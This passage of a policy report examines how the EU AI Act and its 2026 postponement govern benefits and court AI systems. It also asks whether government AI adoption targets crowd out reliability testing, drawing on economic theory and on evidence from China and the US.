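However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example by predicting how reliable they are. A fraud score like Smart Check profiles people, so suppliers of such models cannot use the exemption if the list covers them. US agencies face no similar limit when they decide that a tool's output is not a principal basis for a decision.

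### What the supplier and the agency must show

The Act divides responsibilities between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds and uses its own system is both.

| Duty | Who | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Supplier | Reach an "appropriate" level and state it in the instructions for use |
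| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Both | The supplier makes the system possible to override and stop, and the agency assigns competent staff with the authority to do so |
| Fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | Agency | Describe who may suffer harm, and how staff will oversee the system and handle complaints |
| Registration (Article 49) | Both | Enter the system and its use in an EU database |
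| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Supplier, with information from the agency | Report them to the national authority |

Like the US minimum practices, the accuracy rule sets no minimum level of accuracy. But suppliers must declare the level of accuracy and the measure they used, according to *Article 15*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act. They must also upload the instructions for use when they register a benefits or court system, and that part of the database is public. Anyone could then look up the declared accuracy, which US inventories do not contain.

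The figure could still mislead, as 95% accuracy would for the fraud model in the earlier example. The supplier of an AI system for benefits or courts also checks its own compliance, because of the uses listed in Annex III, only some biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

The oversight rule names automation bias and requires suppliers to help staff stay aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, but the Act does not require agencies to test their reviewers with known errors.

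The fundamental rights assessment covers nearly every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6*. The agency must complete it before first use, send the results to the national authority and put a summary in the database. Like other impact assessments, it does not have to measure how often the system is wrong. Agencies must also tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. OMB dropped a similar requirement for US agencies in 2025.

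National authorities can order a supplier to correct or withdraw a system. Each country decides how far it will fine its own public bodies.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires a supplier to report a serious incident to an outside authority as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident. None of the other governments described so far has a general law requiring such reports for public sector AI. The limit is 15 days after the supplier or the agency becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for some widespread breaches and disruptions of critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The supplier must then investigate and take corrective action, without first altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to respond with appropriate measures.

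One purpose of Article 73 is to give authorities an early warning of harmful patterns, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 but published only this draft, in late September.

Whether a supplier must report errors in a benefits system depends largely on whether they count as serious. The definition includes serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A model that wrongly flags foreigners twice as often as citizens might breach discrimination law. But a model could wrongly flag thousands of people from every group without a clear breach, and the supplier might have nothing to report.

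The time limits also start only when somebody becomes aware of the incident. An agency that relies on appeals could go years without noticing a pattern. The supplier must fix the system, but Article 73 does not require the agency to reopen its past decisions.

### From proposal to postponement

The high-risk rules for benefits and courts were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (19 November 2025), known as the "digital omnibus" on AI, proposed starting them once the technical standards and other support that suppliers needed were available. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026, and the Council of member states followed on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

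| | Original Act | Proposal of November 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits and courts | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
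| Older high-risk systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Registration of systems exempt under Article 6(3) | Required | Abolished | Required, with less detail |

The European Union's final *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes registration of exempt systems as "crucial" for public accountability. But it removes from the entry the list of countries where the supplier offers the system and the short summary of why the supplier thinks the system is not high-risk. The public will still see which of the four conditions the supplier relied on, but a national authority has to request the full assessment to learn the reasoning. European suppliers will therefore not have to publish even the brief justifications that US agencies give.

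### The law in December 2026

As of December 2026, a benefits office does not have to follow the Act's rules on accuracy, human oversight or fundamental rights assessments. The duties to register systems and report incidents have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter and these duties are elsewhere. But they concern high-risk systems, and the article that classifies a benefits model as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. Suppliers therefore probably have nothing to register or report until December 2027, though this is not explicit in the omnibus.

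Other rules already apply. The Act has banned certain practices since February 2025, including some kinds of social scoring, and since August 2026 most public chatbots have had to tell users they are dealing with AI. EU data protection law restricts decisions made by a computer alone, and requires an impact assessment when using personal data is likely to create a high risk. The omnibus weakened the duty to train staff, so employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

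The omnibus now lets agencies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias in their models when other data would not be enough and strict safeguards are in place. This could improve evidence of reliability immediately. The omnibus gives risk scores for public permits as an example of where bias can exclude people. But it does not require agencies to test for bias, and an agency that lacks such data, as Britain's benefits department does for race, would still have to collect it first.

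### A benefits model bought in 2026

Suppose an agency in an EU country buys a new model in October 2026 to recommend whether to pay each benefit claim, and starts using it on 1 December. Under the original Act, the supplier and the agency would have had to comply from the first day, but the omnibus gives them much longer.

| Date | Event | Do the high-risk rules apply to this model? |
|---|---|---|
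| 1 December 2026 | The agency starts using the model | No |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules start for new benefits models | No, because this one is already in use |
| June 2028 | A second agency buys the same version | No, for either agency |
| March 2029 | The supplier considers a major redesign | Only if it goes ahead |
| 2 August 2030 | The final deadline for public authorities | Yes |

The grace period lasts 44 months. If the agency handles 100,000 claims a year and the model gets 5% of them wrong, it will make about 18,000 wrong recommendations before anyone has to declare that error rate. Had the rules applied, the agency could have compared the declared rate with those of competing models before it bought this one, though the rules would not have prevented all of the errors because they set no minimum accuracy.

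The second agency benefits because the grace period covers every copy of the same "type and model". Eligibility depends on when the supplier first sold the system or put it into service, according to recital 39 of the omnibus. A supplier that sells one copy on 1 December 2027 can therefore keep selling the unchanged design to public bodies for another 32 months without meeting the high-risk rules.

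This gives the agency an incentive to delay major fixes. If it finds in 2029 that its model is biased, a major redesign would make all the duties apply immediately, whereas leaving the design alone would postpone them until August 2030. Retraining the model on newer data may not count as a significant change, but the omnibus does not settle this.

Under the original Act, a public body's system that entered service in July 2026 would already have had until August 2030 to comply. The omnibus gave the same deadline to systems that enter service in the following 16 months, while the Commission is encouraging public bodies to adopt AI. Private companies, by contrast, can keep an old system indefinitely if they don't change its design significantly.

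### Arguments over the delay

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A supplier that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it has to guess what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is and how to measure it, and a small company may spend a lot on lawyers and still guess wrong. The other reason was that many countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Several still had not by July 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from FPF, a think tank that studies privacy and technology policy.

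However, systems bought before the delayed rules take effect may be exempt from them for years. Public bodies must comply by August 2030, but by then an agency may have trained its staff around the model and come to depend on the savings.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the omnibus for a different reason. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels has "only bought (itself) more time" without fixing this. If she is right, the same dispute will return before December 2027.

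The Commission's reasons for delay are good for the accuracy rule but weaker for the duties of public bodies. An agency does not need a technical standard to tell claimants that it uses AI or to record who might be harmed if the model is wrong. Its assessment of those harms would have been less complete without the supplier's documents, and some countries had no authority ready to receive it. Lawmakers could still have started these duties in August 2026 and postponed only the ones that depended on the standards.

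An agency buying a model now can close much of the gap through its contract. It can require the supplier to declare in the contract an error rate measured on the agency's own past claims, and to comply fully by December 2027. The omnibus does not prevent this, but a supplier with other customers may refuse or charge more.

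## Do adoption targets crowd out safety checks?

The European Commission urged public bodies to adopt AI while the EU postponed the rules that would make them show how reliable it is. More generally, if a government tracks adoption but not reliability, officials may shift effort from testing AI to launching it. An economic theory explains why this could happen, but it is much harder to show that it has happened, because agencies may also neglect testing for reasons unrelated to targets.

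### The economic argument

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied employees who have several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests were accurate and teachers responded strongly to pay, because a reward affects which duties people work on as well as how hard they work.

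The same reasoning applies to an official who spends *L* hours launching AI tools and *T* hours testing them. If each hour of launching earns a reward *a* and each hour of testing earns *b*, the official chooses the hours that maximise

*aL* + *bT* − *C*(*L* + *T*),

where *C* is the personal cost of working. This cost depends only on the total hours, so moving an hour from testing to launching costs the official nothing and gains *a* − *b*. The official will do both jobs only if *a* equals *b*. If nobody can measure testing, *b* is zero, and any reward for launching draws all the time away from testing. The best contract in the model is then a fixed wage, provided that the unmeasured job is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of work willingly and, if no reward favours one job, divide their time as the employer asks.

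Suppose the official has ten hours. Preparing a tool for launch takes one hour and testing it takes another. One tool in five has a serious fault. The test always finds the fault, and the official then drops the tool. A sound tool is worth $10,000 to the public, while a faulty one does $60,000 of damage if launched. The table shows the average results.

| Hours launching | Hours testing | Tools in use | Faulty tools in use | Net value to the public |
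|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | $40,000 |
| 8 | 2 | 7.6 | 1.2 | −$8,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −$40,000 |

A minister who measures adoption by the number of tools would prefer the last row. Testing lowers that number because it takes time and removes tools that would otherwise have counted.

Skipping the tests is sometimes the better choice, though. If a faulty tool did less than $20,000 of damage, launching all ten would be worth more than testing five. A target that discourages testing may therefore do little harm if the tools only draft internal emails, but a great deal of harm if they stop people's benefits.

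The model also allows for the opposite effect. If work on one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can increase work on both. For example, a benefits office that has staff decide 400 old claims again can use the results to compare AI products and win approval for the best one. An adoption target might therefore encourage the office to build this test. Targets are more likely to crowd out testing where officials see it only as a delay.

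Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured tasks to one employee and hard-to-measure ones to another, so that the person who tests a tool gains nothing from its launch. The US order to adopt AI instead makes Chief AI Officers responsible for both adoption and safeguards. Employers can also restrict activities they cannot measure well, and could, for example, ban the launch of untested tools.

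Rewards can also distort the measure itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils test answers in 1989 to improve her rating. Brookings found that some agencies had listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI use cases in the US inventories, occasionally more than once. But some offices were unsure what to report, so these entries don't prove that anyone padded the count.

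### China's targets

China has set some of the clearest numerical targets for AI adoption. In August 2025 its central government issued the "AI Plus" plan (State Council, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, 2025). Its targets are for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan does not explain what these rates are a share of or how officials should calculate them.

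Neither number applies specifically to government offices. The plan's only goal for them is that AI's role in public governance be "significantly enhanced" by 2027. However, the State Council addressed the plan to every province and ministry, so local officials may feel pressure to show that they use AI. The plan calls for better ways to assess models and prevent invented answers, but has no accuracy target.

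China's detailed advice on language models in government came two months later, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). The internet regulator issued the guidelines jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency that coordinates AI Plus. Under the guidelines, departments should test a model's output, functions and data before launch, monitor its accuracy in use and audit its logs regularly. If a model serves the public, they must review its content, for example by having staff check answers or by comparing several models' answers. The model may only assist officials, and users must see a prominent warning about its limits.

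These checks are sensible, but the two agencies set no minimum accuracy and do not tell departments to publish their results. The agencies evidently saw the danger of adopting AI for its own sake, since they warn against "digital formalism", including "forced or ineffective usage" and building systems without prior review.

The agencies say county governments should normally use models from the government above them instead of building their own. One thorough test could then serve many offices, although a fault it missed would reach all of them. The agencies also want to explore contracts that pay suppliers by usage, which would reward a supplier for a heavily used chatbot whether or not its answers were right.

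### Reported effects in China

Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) cites the NDRC as saying that the overall penetration rate of AI in China's key industries has passed 80%. This does not show whether China has met its 2027 target, which is for smart devices and agents. The figure also measures use rather than results, and the NDRC is responsible for making the policy succeed.

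More than 100 government offices had connected to DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, according to an incomplete count in *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策*, an undated article on problems with the model in public services by 人民中科研究院, a company's research institute. The article says some local governments copied others without checking whether they needed the model or whether it worked, and some spent heavily on computing equipment without getting the results they expected. It gives no error rates. The article may be older than AI Plus, so the copying could have begun without any national target.

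*思考怎能交给AI* ("How can we hand thinking over to AI?"), a letter by a Hebei court official in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, complains that some officials type keywords into an AI tool instead of writing their own reports (洪, 2026). It argues that officials learn about local conditions by writing, so decisions may suffer if they stop. The letter is one person's opinion, and it blames lazy habits and heavy paperwork, not adoption targets.

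### The case for mandates

The best argument for an adoption mandate is that delay also harms people. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (Sidhu and Merluzzi, 2026) reports that eligible Americans miss out on more than $140 billion in federal benefits every year, partly because the forms and eligibility checks are too difficult. If an AI assistant helped people claim 1% of that money, they would receive $1.4 billion a year, and a six-month delay would cost them $700 million. These people would not appear in any audit of wrong decisions, since many of them never applied.

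Sidhu and Merluzzi also describe a licensing office in Wisconsin that used AI to shorten the wait for nurses, builders and others who cannot work without a licence. The office issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, adding an estimated $54 million in wages. Some of the increase may have come from a rise in applications, and the article gives no error rate, but a nurse who starts work three weeks earlier clearly benefits.

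The existing human process may also be poor, as it was for people who called Canada's tax agency, so waiting for a flawless tool can leave people with something worse than an imperfect one.

Finally, many officials will use AI whether or not their government tells them to. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, found that 74% of them use AI. In workplaces with poor access to approved tools, 64% of the most enthusiastic users logged in with personal accounts, and 70% used AI for work without their manager's knowledge. A mandate can replace this scattered use with approved products that the agency can test and monitor, and require safeguards at the same time.

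Official encouragement also helps useful projects survive. Technologists told Brookings that White House directives under both Biden and Trump had given them official backing to innovate in a cautious bureaucracy. Nearly 60% of the US use cases with information on their stage had not moved beyond a pilot.

These are strong reasons to push agencies to use AI, but they do not support every kind of target. Sidhu and Merluzzi cite the unclaimed benefits to argue against targets that count AI tools, because a large share of government AI is used to find fraud and other problems instead of helping people claim. An agency could double its number of use cases without reducing the $140 billion in unclaimed benefits. They would rather measure faster approvals, shorter waits and fewer wrongful denials.

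The cost of delay is also a better argument for fast testing than for no testing. Five caseworkers who spend half an hour on each claim could re-decide 400 old claims in a 40-hour week. Delaying the benefits assistant for that week would cost eligible people about $27 million, while six months of paperwork would cost them 26 times as much. An agency concerned about the people harmed by delay should therefore hire enough testers and prepare the test cases before the tool arrives.

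### Other explanations for weak testing

Agencies might neglect testing even if nobody had set an adoption target. Each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Adoption targets | Launches rise and testing falls after a target begins, most of all where the target affects careers or budgets |
| Lost staff | Testing falls where specialists leave, with or without a target, and launches probably slow down too |
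| Poor data | Offices with bad records test little, even if they have enough staff and no target |
| Vendor secrecy | Agencies have less evidence about tools they buy than about tools they build |
| Weak penalties | Agencies skip checks with or without a target, and test more once somebody enforces the rules |

The US evidence fits several of these explanations. Brookings found that most deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards, while the number of use cases grew by 69% in a year. Crowding out would produce roughly this pattern. But the safeguards finding is based on inventory entries at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether agencies tested less than before, and a tool with an incomplete entry may have been tested well.

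Staff losses, rather than adoption targets, could be a serious explanation for gaps in safety checks. The federal government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, but only about 1,600 of the advertisements mentioned AI skills. It posted 318 of these in 2024, but only 160 for full-time roles between the start of 2025 and Brookings' study in April 2026. Many recent recruits were still on probation when the job cuts began, which made them easier to dismiss. The tax agency suspended its central reviews of AI tools in the same period.

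The order to adopt AI came in April 2025, in the middle of these cuts, so a comparison of testing before and after the order would mix its effects with those of the cuts. The order and the cuts may also have a common cause, since a government that expects AI to replace staff has a reason both to push adoption and to dismiss people who could have tested the AI.

Vendor secrecy could matter because contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed US tools for which agencies reported the developer. However, Brookings does not compare the safeguards of bought tools with those of tools agencies built themselves. Most entries also leave out the developer, and those that include it may come from more careful offices.

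Poor data alone does not explain why an agency launches many AI tools and tests few of them, because bad records should make a tool harder to launch as well as to test. Poor data is still an obstacle in Britain, where most government bodies in one survey named it as a barrier to AI.

Weak penalties are a better-supported explanation. US agencies often failed to follow earlier AI rules too, and some filled in missing entries or withdrew tools as the April 2026 deadline approached. This explanation is also compatible with crowding out. In the model, a penalty for poor testing has the same effect as a reward for good testing, so it raises *b*. An adoption target draws effort away from testing only if *b* is too low relative to the reward for adoption. In that case, a government could solve the problem by enforcing its safety rules while keeping the target.

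### What the Google-sponsored survey adds

Public First's survey suggests that a government can encourage adoption and set rules at the same time, which seems at first to contradict the crowding-out argument. Among public servants who had clear rules and support from their leaders, 91% felt confident using AI, compared with 45% of those without them. Singapore has promoted AI strongly but also gives its staff clear guidance, and 73% of them know what they may use AI for.

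The index scores countries on enthusiasm, education, access to tools, confidence in the rules, and how far AI is part of everyday work, but not on reliability. A country could rank first even if its tools were often wrong. The experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers showed that confidence is a poor substitute for test results.

Some of the survey's comparisons are also close to circular. Public First defines "empowerment" partly as feeling confident about using AI at work, then reports that people in workplaces with high empowerment feel more confident. Some of that difference would appear even if clear rules had no effect.

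Google sells AI to governments and would benefit from several of the recommendations, such as faster access to the latest tools and training from technology companies, but that does not make the survey answers false. The figures on personal accounts are useful because they show a risk that official inventories miss. However, the survey cannot show whether pressure to adopt AI makes officials test less, because its published results do not cover how much testing officials do.

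### How researchers could find out

Researchers could start with the US inventories and check whether the tools an agency bought or the ones it built have more complete safeguards. Comparing tools within one agency would remove the effect of differences between agencies in budgets, managers and staffing. The bought and built tools could still differ in complexity, because agencies may buy the most complicated ones.

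To separate the effect of a target from the effect of staff losses, researchers need to compare similar offices that lost similar numbers of staff, where only some received a target. Suppose the share of new tools with a documented test falls from 60% to 40% in offices with a target, and from 60% to 50% in the others. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the target would account for 10 points of the 20-point fall. China might offer such a comparison, since Xinhua reports that local governments are writing their own AI plans. But a province that chooses an ambitious target may already differ from its neighbours.

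A randomised trial would be more convincing. A government could assign offices by lottery to four groups:

- no target and no published error rates;
- an adoption target only;
- published error rates only;
- an adoption target and published error rates.

If targets crowd out testing, offices with only a target should test least, and publishing error rates should close much of the gap with other offices. If weak accountability is the main problem, publication should increase testing by about the same amount with or without a target. If offices simply lack testers, neither targets nor publication will affect testing much. The government could check this last explanation by also using a lottery to give some offices in every group extra specialists.

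The trial would need a fairly large government. Suppose 60% of tools receive a proper test without a target and 45% with one. Researchers would need about 170 tools in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because tools in the same office share managers and are likely to receive similar treatment. The United States reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, so a US trial would probably have to include less consequential tools or run for several years.

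An outside team should measure the results by re-deciding a random sample of each office's cases. If researchers only counted tests, offices could run many quick, easy ones, and the trial would repeat the mistake it was meant to study. China's plan already calls for "AI social experiments" in governance, and a government setting a new target could run this trial by introducing the target in some offices a year before the rest.
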